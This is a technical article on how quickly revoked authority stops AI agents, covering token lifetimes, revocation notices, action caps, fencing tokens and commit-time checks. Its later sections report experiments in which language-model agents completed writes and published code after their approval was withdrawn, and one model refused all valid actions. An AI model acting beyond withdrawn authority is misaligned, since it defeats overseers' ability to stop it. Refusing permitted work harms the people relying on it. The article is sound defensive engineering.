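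In January, McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. Website operators have to request them, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. The CA/Browser Forum's rules do not require certificate authorities to support revocation for certificates that last seven days or less. Let's Encrypt chose a lifetime below that limit to leave room for errors in date calculations, according to its planners in *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*, a thread on its community forum. It had once issued 90-day certificates that lasted one second too long.

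In 2011, Adam Langley of Google proposed certificates that last only a few days, in a post that Huston quotes. An authority could revoke a certificate by not renewing it. A six-hour outage would not matter, because only an outage of several days would leave sites without valid certificates.

Huston doubts that the current changes go far enough. Attackers now exploit a stolen key within minutes, so he sees little difference between 90 days and 45, or even between 45 days and seven. His objection is sound for any single theft, because the harm is done long before any of these certificates expires. Shorter lifetimes still help indirectly by keeping revocation lists small, since a list only has to include certificates that have not yet expired. For an agent, even 160 hours is far too long, because a worker making 20 calls a second could make 11.5 million calls in that time.

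### Refresh tokens and standing keys

A one-minute access token offers little protection if the agent also has a refresh token that lasts for months. The issuer can refuse each time the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, but it will do so only if someone has withdrawn the grant and the issuer checks the grant's current status. An administrator who lets the access token expire but forgets the refresh token has not ended the agent's access.

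Standing keys, which have no expiry date, create the same problem when they can be used to obtain other credentials. The lag then has an extra term:

worst revocation lag = time the key keeps working + lifetime of the last credential it creates + clock error

The deleted AWS keys kept working for about four seconds, so an attacker could use one at the last moment to obtain a one-hour credential and keep access for about an hour and four seconds after the deletion.

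Huston describes a harder case on the web, in which an attacker who holds a site's stolen key may be able to obtain new certificates for their own keys. Revoking the original certificate does not affect the new ones, so the site's owner has to find each one and persuade the authority that issued it to revoke it. Meanwhile, the attacker can obtain more. An engineer should therefore list every credential that can create another and record what each has created.

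Separating the power to create credentials from the power to renew them also limits the damage an attacker can do. In a system Stubblebine describes, an offline authority issues long-lived certificates and an online server countersigns them for short periods. A service accepts a certificate only while both signatures are valid. An attacker who takes over the online server can prolong existing access but can't create new identities.

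### Renewal without a reason

Gray and Cheriton noticed that a workstation that renews its file leases in advance will keep renewing them even when it is idle. Agents can do the same. If the worker's software keeps renewing its token after the shop's price update finishes, the worker keeps permission to change prices, because nobody has told the issuer to stop granting renewals.

If a worker renews its token only when it has a call to make, an idle worker's token will expire, but a malfunctioning worker that keeps making calls will also keep renewing. The issuer should link each grant to a task with a deadline, and refuse renewal once the task is closed or the deadline has passed. A price update that should take an hour could have a deadline two hours after it starts. If the update needs longer, someone has to extend the deadline, and the shop has to plan for an update that stops halfway.

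### A single harmful call

Even a one-second token lets a worker make 20 calls, and a single call can delete the database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

The approval the shop requires for each deletion could be a credential that names one database and works only once. Its lifetime would then determine only how long an unused approval stays valid.

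## End authority before the credential expires

A service that relies on expiry alone may accept the shop's 15-minute tokens for up to 15 minutes after the head of finance revokes the agent's authority. It can stop accepting them sooner if it checks each token with the issuer, or if the issuer sends it a revocation notice. The issuer can also limit how many actions each credential covers, so a fast agent uses up its credential well before it expires.

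### Ask the issuer at the moment of use

With token introspection, the payments service asks the issuer whether a worker's token is still active. Richer requires the issuer to run every applicable check, including whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether this service may accept it. The service must also prove its identity, because otherwise an attacker could guess tokens until the issuer reported one as active.

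The issuer reports an inactive token in an ordinary successful reply, without giving a reason. Code that checks only whether the lookup succeeded will therefore accept revoked tokens.

In the worst case, someone revokes the authority just after the issuer has sent a positive reply:

worst lag = time for the reply to arrive + time the service reuses it

If replies take 50 milliseconds and the service never reuses them, the shop's ten workers can make about 10 calls after the revocation. If the service reuses each reply for ten seconds, they can make about 2,000.

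If each service reuses replies for ten seconds, the load falls from 200 lookups a second to one a second for each service that the ten workers use. Ten-second tokens would create similar traffic, but with introspection each service can choose its own interval. The payments service can look up the token for every payment, while the stock service reuses replies for a minute.

Introspection makes every service depend on the issuer, and some issuers don't offer it, including Microsoft's Entra ID, which issues tokens for the company's business cloud services. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security consultancy ERNW, says Microsoft considers an extra round trip on every call too much overhead.

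### Limit how old the answer may be

Zanzibar, Google's internal permission service (Pang et al., 2019), keeps copies of permission records in data centers around the world. A nearby server can answer a permission check quickly if it may use records that are a few seconds old. Such a server could miss a recent revocation, so Zanzibar links the age of the records to the age of the content they protect.

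When someone changes a document, the application gets a marker encoding the time from Zanzibar and stores it with the new version. The application sends this marker with every later permission check for that version. Zanzibar must then use permission records at least as recent as the marker.

Suppose the head of finance removes the agent's access to a folder of supplier contracts at 10:05 and adds a new contract at 10:06. The new contract's marker dates from 10:06, so every check on it takes the removal into account. A check on a contract added last week may use records from just before 10:05, so the agent might still be able to open it for a few seconds after the removal. Zanzibar allows this because the agent could already have read that contract before 10:05.

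This reasoning doesn't apply to payments. Permission to pay an invoice at 10:04 doesn't entitle the agent to pay one at 10:06. The payments service would have to request a check against the latest records, which Zanzibar also offers but is slower. Stubblebine's limit on the age of evidence suits payments better because it compares the evidence with the current time.

### Send notices to the enforcement points

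The issuer can also notify services of a revocation, so that they don't need to check for one. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards group, approved three specifications for this in September 2025. Two of them are the Shared Signals Framework, which delivers security events from one system to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines how systems report changes to a session. A separate CAEP interoperability profile is unfinished. The working group decided on September 15 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

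Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a large system based on CAEP. A revocation goes through these steps:

1. A client, such as an email program, obtains an access token from Entra ID.
2. An administrator revokes the user's sessions, and Entra ID sends a notice to the email service.
3. The client presents its token, which has not expired.
4. The service finds the notice, refuses the request and tells the client to get a new token.
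5. The client returns to Entra ID, which reviews the user's access and asks the user to sign in again.

The last step protects less when the client is an agent. A person has to sign in again, but a program with its own standing key can obtain a new token immediately unless the issuer refuses. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an application's identity as compromised and revokes its access. Administrators need a separate policy to block the application from signing in again.

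Services also have to store each notice until every token it covers has expired. The longer the tokens last, the more notices each service must keep and search.

In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposed a standard request that a security tool could send an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in. The shop's monitor could start a revocation this way without waiting for staff, but the issuer would still have to inform the payments service. The draft was an individual submission to the IETF, an internet standards body. The IETF did not endorse it, and it expired in August 2026.

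### How long notices take

Microsoft aims for near real time but warns that a notice may take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay in four Microsoft services by triggering each kind of event three times and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams usually refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had revoked the user's sessions. Microsoft Graph, the general interface to Microsoft's business data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW treats these figures as rough indications because it ran few trials.

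Network location rules took effect immediately in every test, which ERNW takes as evidence that the notification channel is sound. But Microsoft's description suggests that the service could have refused requests without waiting for a notice, because it already has a copy of the location rule and can see where each request comes from. When an administrator changes the rule, the new version may take up to a day to reach the service.

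At the shop's full speed of 200 calls a second, these delays would allow:

| Delay | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds (slow end of the usual range for SharePoint and Teams) | 8,000 |
| 5 minutes (slow cases for Exchange) | 60,000 |
| 15 minutes (Microsoft's stated maximum) | 180,000 |
| 28 hours (no notice arrives, longest token) | 20,160,000 |

### Longer tokens in exchange for notices

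The 28 hours in the table is the longest Microsoft lets a token last where notices can end it early. The default is one hour. Microsoft had tried shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It says that relying on notices and allowing longer lifetimes does not weaken security.

Longer-lived tokens help during outages. In an example from Microsoft, an application receives a 24-hour token and tries to renew it after 12 hours. If renewal fails, it can keep using the existing token for another 12 hours.

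The benefit depends on how reliably notices arrive. Suppose they normally take five minutes, and compare a 28-hour token that relies on them with a one-hour token that relies only on expiry. If someone revokes each token just after the issuer creates it, and a share *p* of notices never arrives, the average lags in minutes are equal when:

5 × (1 − p) + 1,680 × p = 60

This gives a *p* of about 3.3%. If a larger share of notices fails, the longer-lived token has the longer average lag. Its worst-case lag is 28 times as long even if failures are rare.

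Some revocations may not trigger a notice. ERNW notes that removing a role or a group membership is not among Microsoft's documented events, and Microsoft warns that group membership changes can need up to a day to take effect. The shop would face this problem if the head of finance wanted to withdraw the agent's permission to pay suppliers but let it keep changing prices. Microsoft's workaround is to revoke all of the user's sessions.

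Continuous evaluation also has limited coverage. ERNW inspected tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found support for it in 33, seven of which issued tokens with the extended lifetime. The client must ask for this kind of token with each request, so an attacker who has stolen a refresh token can ask for an ordinary access token instead, which the notices don't affect.

Programs that act under their own identities have fewer options. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits support to requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud creates and maintains for programs. An engineer who runs an agent under a managed identity can't count on revocation notices to stop it.

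The shop should keep its 15-minute tokens and add notices. A notice would usually cut the lag to seconds or minutes. If the notice failed, expiry would still limit the lag to 15 minutes, plus clock error. The shop should use the expiry time to calculate how long to hold payments, because a network fault or an attacker may block the notice.

### A delivered notice may change nothing

An issuer can receive confirmation that a revocation notice arrived before the notice has stopped anything. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which an issuer sent notices to two receivers. Each receiver passed them on to four gateways, which enforced access to the tools. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

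That receiver still accepted the notice, stored it and sent the issuer a confirmation, but the revocation never reached its four gateways. Of the 225 calls in each run, 112 went through, and each created a file or a database row. No calls went through when the connection worked, or after the researchers restored it. They repeated the test 30 times on each of two separately built installations and got the same result every time.

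The proportion reflects the setup, in which the cut-off gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, and doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice. In a smaller test, an AI agent could choose its next call after seeing each result. When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateway refused them all. When the revocation didn't reach the gateway, the agent made 344 calls, which changed files or database records 145 times.

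Liu and colleagues conclude that confirmation has to come from every enforcement point, together with evidence that no further effects occurred. They also tested a receiver that collects notices from the issuer at intervals. This worked, but the receiver could not retrieve a notice that another receiver had already acknowledged, because the issuer had marked it as delivered. The shop's issuer should therefore keep resending a notice until the payments service itself confirms that it is refusing the old tokens.

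### Cap the actions on each credential

Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by number of actions instead of time. The issuer gives an agent a credential that covers *n* actions. When the agent has used them, it must ask for another credential, and the issuer refuses if someone has revoked the authority. However fast the agent works, it can take at most *n* actions on that credential after the revocation.

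He compared this method with three others in simulations, running each combination ten times. In the table, *v* is the number of actions per *tick*, or step of simulated time, and the last three columns give the average number of unauthorized actions.

| Method | Upper limit | Sales agent | Bank payments | Automatic detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push notices | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
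| Periodic checks | v × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Lease | v × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Cap | n | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The cap allowed the fewest actions only in the sales agent scenario, where one agent took 100 actions a tick, the lease lasted 60 ticks and the cap was 50 actions. The results depend heavily on these choices, since a lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions.

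Parakhin reports that all four results for the sales agent match his formulas exactly. But his calculation for periodic checks, 100 × (1 + 23), uses a network delay of one tick, while his list of settings gives five. A five-tick delay would raise the limit from 2,400 to 2,800.

In the bank scenario, an attacker takes over a payments agent at tick 100, and the issuer must revoke a chain of three delegated agents. Push notices did best, and the cap did slightly worse than the lease. The timing favored both the lease and the cap. The lease lasted 120 ticks, so it had only 20 left when the revocation came. Each agent acted in about half of the ticks, so by tick 100 it would have used about 50 of the 60 actions its credential allowed. That left about 30 actions across the three agents, close to the observed 32.3.

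If the revocation had come just after renewal, each agent could have taken another 60 actions under the cap. A new 120-tick lease would have allowed about the same number, because an agent that acts every other tick takes 60 actions in 120 ticks. At this speed and with these settings, the cap protects no better than the lease.

In the third scenario, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 actions a tick, and a monitor detects this and revokes its access. Parakhin reports that the cap reduced unauthorized actions 184-fold compared with the lease. But the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease never expired. Its 2,950.8 unauthorized actions are 12 actions a tick multiplied by the 245.9 ticks left in the run. A 60-tick lease would have allowed at most 720, which would reduce the cap's advantage to 45-fold or less.

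Periodic checks did best in this scenario, allowing a tenth as many actions as push notices, although their worst-case limit is higher. Parakhin explains that the agent's next check happened to come soon after the revocation, while the push method had to wait for its broadcast to reach the agents. An engineer can use the formulas to set a worst-case limit but not to predict which method will do best in ordinary operation.

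All three scenarios had at most ten agents, all of which followed the rules. In the push simulations, the issuer notified the agents, which then stopped. A hijacked agent could ignore the notice, so the shop has to notify the services that receive the agent's requests.

### When a cap helps

A credential that has both a cap and an expiry time stops working at whichever limit comes first. If *R* is the time left before it expires, then:

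actions after revocation ≤ the smaller of n and v × R

The cap therefore helps only when *v × R* is greater than *n*. For a shop worker making 20 calls a second, a cap of 1,000 calls helps if more than 50 seconds remain, and a cap of 50 helps if more than 2.5 seconds remain.

The shop's workers renew their 15-minute tokens every three minutes, so a token always has at least 12 minutes left while the issuer is working. In that time a worker could make 14,400 calls, and a cap of 1,000 would prevent at least 93% of them. The payments service accepts a token for only one minute, which allows 1,200 calls. The same cap would help there only if the revocation came within the first ten seconds of that minute.

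When actions are slow, the expiry time is a tighter limit than the cap. A worker that pays one invoice a minute can pay about 15 during the life of a 15-minute token, so it would never reach a cap of 50 payments. With only the cap, it could continue paying for 50 minutes. The shop should therefore use both limits.

Parakhin recommends that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not have time-limited credentials. The formula doesn't support a rule this general, because at ten calls a second a one-second lease allows ten calls, fewer than the 50 in his own example.

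Caps also create traffic, since each worker needs *v / n* new credentials a second. The shop's ten workers would together send the issuer four requests a second with a cap of 50, and one every five seconds with a cap of 1,000. Parakhin calculates that 2% of actions need an extra round trip with a cap of 50, and 10% with a cap of 10.

For a worker at constant speed, a cap of 50 calls works like a 2.5-second lease and creates the same traffic. The cap is more useful when speed varies, because an idle worker doesn't need to renew and one that suddenly speeds up gets no extra calls.

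Such a cap does nothing while a problem goes unnoticed, because the issuer keeps replacing used credentials until someone revokes the authority. In the typical five minutes before anyone decides to revoke, the shop's workers could still make 60,000 calls in batches of 1,000. To limit harm during that time, the shop needs an hourly or daily limit that the issuer won't renew automatically.

### Who keeps the count

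In Parakhin's simulation, each agent counts its own remaining actions and asks for a new credential when none are left. A real agent under an attacker's control could stop counting, so the service that accepts the actions has to keep the count. The service must check the count and reduce it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both be accepted when only one action is left. The count must also survive a restart, or each restart would give the agent a full allowance.

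Counting is harder when several services accept the same credential. Suppose a token with a cap of 50 works at the shop's price, stock, email and payments services. If each service counts separately, the worker can take 200 actions. The same happens if one service runs on four servers that don't share a count.

A central counter would keep the total at 50, but every action would need a lookup, which brings back the overhead of introspection. The shop could instead divide the allowance and give each service 12 actions. A worker that needed to change 30 prices would then have to stop after 12, even if it had no use for the other services. As a compromise, each service could reserve ten actions at a time from the central counter. This needs about a tenth of the lookups and keeps the total within 50, although one service may hold unused reservations that another needs.

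The issuer also has to limit how many credentials each worker has at once. If each credential is capped at 50 actions, a worker that requests ten before using any of them can take 500 actions. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for AI agents and named limits on cumulative effects as one of the two main gaps in existing designs.

### The most harmful n actions

Parakhin warns that an attacker could choose which *n* actions to take. The worst loss is therefore the sum of the *n* most harmful actions that the credential allows, and an average day's activity may be a poor guide to it. If the shop's worker usually pays invoices of about $400, 50 payments would normally total about $20,000. Under a cap of 50 payments, an attacker who can submit invoices of $10,000 could take $500,000.

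The payments service could instead enforce a cap in dollars by subtracting each invoice from a $5,000 allowance and refusing any invoice larger than what remains. If a payment times out, the service should count the money as spent until the bank confirms that the payment failed. Otherwise, the worker could spend the same allowance again while the first payment was still going through.

The value of customer records is harder to measure. A cap of 50 records still lets a hijacked worker pick the 50 customers whose details would sell for the most. If the credential lists the customers whose orders the worker is handling, the attacker can read only those customers' records.

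## Put the deciding check where the action takes effect

Expiry times, notices and caps give an enforcement point a reason to refuse a request, but none of them helps if the check happens too early. Suppose one of the shop's workers holds a one-minute lease on the price list, so that no other worker can edit the list at the same time. With 20 seconds left, the worker checks its lease, prepares a new price and then freezes for half a minute. The lease runs out, and the issuer gives it to another worker, which writes its own prices. The first worker then resumes without checking its lease again and overwrites them.

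Kleppmann (2016) described this failure in a critique of Redlock, a method for granting such leases with the Redis database. HBase, a distributed database, once had the same bug. Checking the lease again immediately before writing doesn't fix it, because the worker can also pause between that check and the write. A slow disk or a busy processor can cause a pause, and some programming languages stop a program to reclaim unused memory, occasionally for several minutes. Even if the worker sends its request in time, the network may deliver it late. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

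### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's fix is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time the lock service grants the lease. The client sends its number with every write, and the storage server rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has processed. In his example, one client receives 33 and pauses until its lease expires. Another client then receives 34 and writes. When the first client resumes and sends its write with 33, the server rejects it. The server only compares two numbers, so the check works even when clocks are wrong or a client pauses for a long time.

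The storage server has to compare the fencing tokens itself. Antirez, who created Redlock, describes the token in his reply to Kleppmann as a number that the database uses in its write transaction. Redlock can't supply fencing tokens because it labels each lock with a random value, which doesn't show which lock is newer. The etcd developers, whose database helps programs coordinate, provide two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease failure and its fix.

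The payments service refuses requests numbered 33 only after it has processed one numbered 34. If the head of finance revokes the agent's authority and nobody receives a new grant, no request with a higher number will arrive, and 33 will keep working. To make the revocation take effect, the issuer therefore has to send the payments service a fence with the number 34. The fence takes as long to arrive as a revocation notice would, but it covers every request under the older grant, including unlisted requests still in the network.

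A hijacked worker could also claim a higher number, so the issuer should put the number inside the signed credential. The issuer should also use a separate series for each kind of authority, so that a fence against payments doesn't stop price changes.

### Make the check and the commit one step

A fencing token works because the server compares the numbers as part of the write. The same rule applies to any authority: the service should check it in the same indivisible step as the commit. Databases provide such steps as transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. The shop's payments service could release a payment like this:

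1. Start a transaction and lock the record of the agent's authority to pay.
2. Confirm that the authority is in force and covers this invoice, payee and amount.
3. Mark the payment as released to the bank.
4. Commit the transaction, which also removes the lock.

A revocation has to change the locked record, so it must either finish before step 1 or wait until after step 4. If it finishes first, the service refuses the payment. If it waits, the payment counts as made before the revocation. Once the head of finance sees a completed revocation, the payments service therefore cannot release another payment. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested such a race with and without a lock in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. A withdrawal that came between the check and the write had to wait when there was a lock, but without one the write went through after the withdrawal.

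The transaction should run at the last point where the service can still withhold the payment. The head of finance tried to stop the queued payment at 10:02, and that point came at 10:05. Surapani and colleagues would decide whether to allow the payment when the agent calls the tool, which happened at 10:00, before the revocation.

Santos-Grueiro compared five designs for a support-ticket system that kept approvals in one service and tickets in another. A program withdrew the approval either before or after the last preliminary check.

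| What the design checks | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change applied | Change applied |
| The ticket's version, in the same step as the write | Change applied | Change applied |
| Approval and version, by the client | Refused | Change applied |
| Approval and version, in a separate step before the write | Refused | Change applied |
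| A single-use reservation, in the same step as the write | Refused | Refused |

The version check is indivisible, but it only tests whether the ticket has changed, and withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket. The next two designs test the right facts, but too early. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs because the timing was scripted, so the table shows where each design fails but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

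Authority can also run out without anyone revoking it. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily budget of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Both checks use the total of 9 and allow the transfer, so the team spends 11. An ordinary database does not detect a conflict, because the two transfers change different accounts.

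Peng and Wu consider an outcome correct only if running the operations one at a time, in some order, could have produced it, with each operation checked against the state just before it took effect. In a test with 256 competing requests, designs that joined the check to the effect approved exactly 50, while a design that checked first and acted later approved about 79 on average. Putting Cedar, a widely used policy engine, in front of the same two separate steps led to about 81 approvals, so better-written rules don't help if the figures they use are out of date.

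A single lock on the whole system also kept the total at 50, but it makes unrelated work wait. Peng and Wu's design locks only the records the rule reads and those the action reads or changes, such as one team's budget. If a request needs a person's approval, the system can set the money aside while the person decides, or it can check the budget again afterwards, which may mean refusing an action the person has just approved.

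### Five kinds of evidence

The transaction above relies on one record to show whether an action is authorized. Often that information is spread across several services. Santos-Grueiro's *commit-time authorization* sorts it into five kinds of evidence, shown here for a supplier payment.

| Evidence | What the payments service must confirm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval for this exact action is in force | The head of finance approved $400 for this invoice |
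| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier's bank details are the same as when she approved |
| Dependency | Work that had to come first is complete | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The payee, amount and invoice number agree |
| Eligibility | This route may still act | Nobody has cancelled the task the worker belongs to |

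Every policy must require a grant and a binding. Whether it also requires the other three depends on the action. For instance, the shop might pay for a subscription that has no delivery to confirm.

A complete set of this evidence is a *justification*, and the service may commit an action only if at least one justification is complete and current. The order of the words matters:

- Correct: there is one justification in which every required item holds.
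- Wrong: for every required item, there is some justification in which it holds.

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show the difference. The owner gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, making it version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version, then revokes that approval.

| | Is the approval in force? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
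| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, version 8 |

A service that checks each column separately finds an approval in force and a reference to the current version, so it allows the change. But no approval still in force is for a change to version 8. Every item is genuine, so verifying signatures doesn't reveal the mistake.

The fix is to label each item with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and to refuse any mixture. Alternatively, the approval can state the version it covers. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier test from one integration, the mixed approvals let a write through, and restoring the test stopped it. A machine-checked proof shows that the method is sound in a formal model, provided issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier, but the proof doesn't cover the software built from the model. Santos-Grueiro constructed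 all the known cases of mixed approvals, so it's unclear how much trouble they cause in practice.

The rule also means that revoking one approval may not stop an action. If two managers have separately approved the same payment and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough to justify it. An administrator who wants to stop the payment has to revoke both, so the issuer should be able to list every grant that covers it.

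### Approvals that covered something else

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, in which vendors describe flaws they have fixed, for the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. In five of them, something changed after an action was approved. For example, if a user approved running a script and someone then rewrote it, OpenClaw would still run it. In another of the five, OpenClaw carried out a queued action even though an administrator had since tightened the policy.

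In the other 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. One version of Cursor showed the user a command but left out its arguments. Claude Code could install a plug-in from a branch with the same name as the exact version the user had approved. Faster revocation would have prevented none of these 12, because the products didn't tie the action to the approval. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

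Popular agent toolkits also have this gap. Once a person has approved a call, the approval features in LangChain and the OpenHands SDK run it without rechecking the approval. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts between approval and execution in 23 LangChain runs, and LangChain applied all 28 pending writes without authority. A version with one check before the tool and another inside the ticket service refused them all.

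### Telling the agent compared with stopping the action

A simpler remedy would be to inform the agent and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models on 18 office-style tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a record. The instructions allowed that change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, a program withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Each task was run with two different interventions of this kind, giving 36 runs per model for each of three arrangements: no signal, a notice to the agent, and a tool the agent could use to ask about its status.

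| Model | Unauthorized completions, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer many of the requests, which also makes its results harder to compare.

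The agents were less careless than the first column suggests. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of their tools could have revealed the change, so they could not complete the task with authority or know that they lacked it. In the other 14, rereading the records would have shown the problem, but GPT still completed eight of them without authority and Sonnet completed nine.

Notices helped every model and almost eliminated unauthorized completions for the three strongest. The status tool helped only when a model used it. After the change, GPT checked its status in 34 of the 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

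A notice comes too late if the agent has already sent its request. In 12 of the 15 unauthorized completions with a notice, Qwen had issued the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. In the LangChain runs, the approved call ran without giving the model another turn, so the model had no chance to stop it.

Cautious models can also refuse valid actions. In a separate test, each model was given the result of a validity check and then had to commit or abort, with no chance to check again. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 actions marked invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions.

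When the service checked authority at the moment of the write, no unauthorized write went through for any model. This was guaranteed, because the service and the program that scored the runs applied the same rule. The result confirms that the code worked as intended, but not that the rule was right. The check also refused none of the valid writes in the runs where nothing changed, which is more informative. In 42 of the runs with a change, the agent could still finish the task legitimately, for example by obtaining a fresh version of a record. GPT did so in 30 of them and Sonnet in 16.

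A study of coding agents had a similar result. The agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library, and published their changes to a production repository. In one setup, someone revoked permission to publish after the agent had read the approval, without telling the agent, and the repository checked only that the code was based on the expected version. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four of these runs, and all 12 revoked changes reached production. When the approval was checked in the same step as publication, none did, which the design again guaranteed.

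After 11 of those 12 refusals, the agents followed their instructions and published to a staging area instead, which a separate permission allowed. In the remaining run, the agent stopped. Gemma and Qwen rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing had changed, so their results are little evidence about revocation.

All 12 unauthorized fixes passed their software tests, so an engineer who measured only task success would have counted them as successes. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. Its scoring program compares the final database with the expected one and gave full marks to every revoked change the models completed.

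The shop should therefore enforce the rule at the services and also send notices, so the agents don't waste effort on actions the services will refuse.

### When approval and resource belong to different services

A single transaction works if one database holds both the authority and the resource it governs. In the shop, the issuer records approvals and the payments service records payments, and neither can lock the other's records. The simplest solution would be to move the record of payment authority into the payments service's database, but every service would then need its own way to grant and withdraw authority.

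Santos-Grueiro's alternative is a *reservation*, a short-lived approval for one exact action:

1. The worker asks the issuer for permission to make a particular payment.
2. The issuer checks the full justification and signs a reservation. It lists the payment, the version of the record it applies to, an expiry time and a number that the worker can use only once.
3. The worker sends the reservation to the payments service.
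4. In one transaction, the payments service checks the reservation, records its number as used and releases the payment.

If the issuer revokes the authority between steps 2 and 4, the reservation still works. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

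If τ is how long a reservation lasts, and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, then:

longest time from issue to use = τ + 2ε

One ε allows for a fast clock at the issuer, and the other allows for a slow clock at the payments service. With τ at 300 milliseconds and ε at 5, a revocation takes effect at the payments service within 310 milliseconds, even if no notice arrives. The write may finish slightly later, because the service reads its clock just before committing.

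Each reservation covers one payment, so the number of payments after a revocation can't exceed the number of unused reservations. If the issuer allows each of the ten workers one unused reservation at a time, at most ten payments can still go through.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) avoids even this delay. Its permits are also single-use and tied to one action, but the component that carries out the action checks them against current revocation records. When Santos-Grueiro ran the software, it refused a permit whose underlying approval had been withdrawn before the permit expired. It also accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket when the action was on version 8, so an application would have to check facts like the ticket's version itself. The component carrying out the action also needs up-to-date revocation records at the moment of the write. If another service holds them, the component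 has to ask that service or rely on a copy, which brings back the original problem.

### What it costs

Santos-Grueiro compared a general-purpose checker, which different services can share, with code written to make the same checks for one service. The general checker added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for deciding whether to admit a request. The whole path, in which the client gets a decision, then obtains and uses a reservation, took a median of 47 to 57 milliseconds.

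One of the shop's workers makes a call every 50 milliseconds, so obtaining a reservation for each call would take up most of its time. Payments and deletions are rare, so the shop can easily obtain reservations for those, but it should read stock records with an ordinary token.

Recording used numbers durably may account for much of the time. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) found that a similar mechanism took 87 microseconds when it only issued and verified an authorization. In a different setup that also stored each use permanently, the median was 21 milliseconds.

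Very short reservations may expire before the worker can use them. Santos-Grueiro had sixteen workers request reservations at once, each for a different record:

| Reservation lasts | All workers in one process, desktop | One process per worker, one cloud machine | One process per worker, two cloud machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.13% completed | 95.5% | 96.75% |
| 300 ms | not measured | 99.95% | 100% |
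| 1 s | 98.69% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the difference comes from the client program. When all sixteen workers shared one process, a reservation typically waited 342 milliseconds before its worker used it, compared with about 21 milliseconds when each worker had its own process. An engineer should measure this wait before choosing τ. If a reservation expires, the worker only has to try again, whereas a longer τ lets revoked authority keep working for longer. For the shop's payments, 300 milliseconds looks like a reasonable starting value.

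Longer reservations don't help when workers compete for the same record. With sixteen workers and one shared record, exactly one write in each group succeeded, because it changed the version that the other 15 reservations referred to. A single agent can also cause this conflict. All five models sometimes sent two changes to the same ticket at once, both approved for version 7, so the first change made the second approval out of date. The shop should tie approvals to the smallest relevant record, such as one invoice instead of the supplier's whole account.

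### Where the check stops working

A commit-time check protects only the actions that pass through it. Zheng and Yang point out that an agent can leak the same data through email, a web request, a browser, a system command or another agent, so the check has to cover the effect, not just one tool. Peng and Wu exclude direct database writes and administrators' scripts from their guarantee unless these follow the same locking rules. In the shop, only the payments service should hold the credentials for the bank, and workers should have no direct access to its database.

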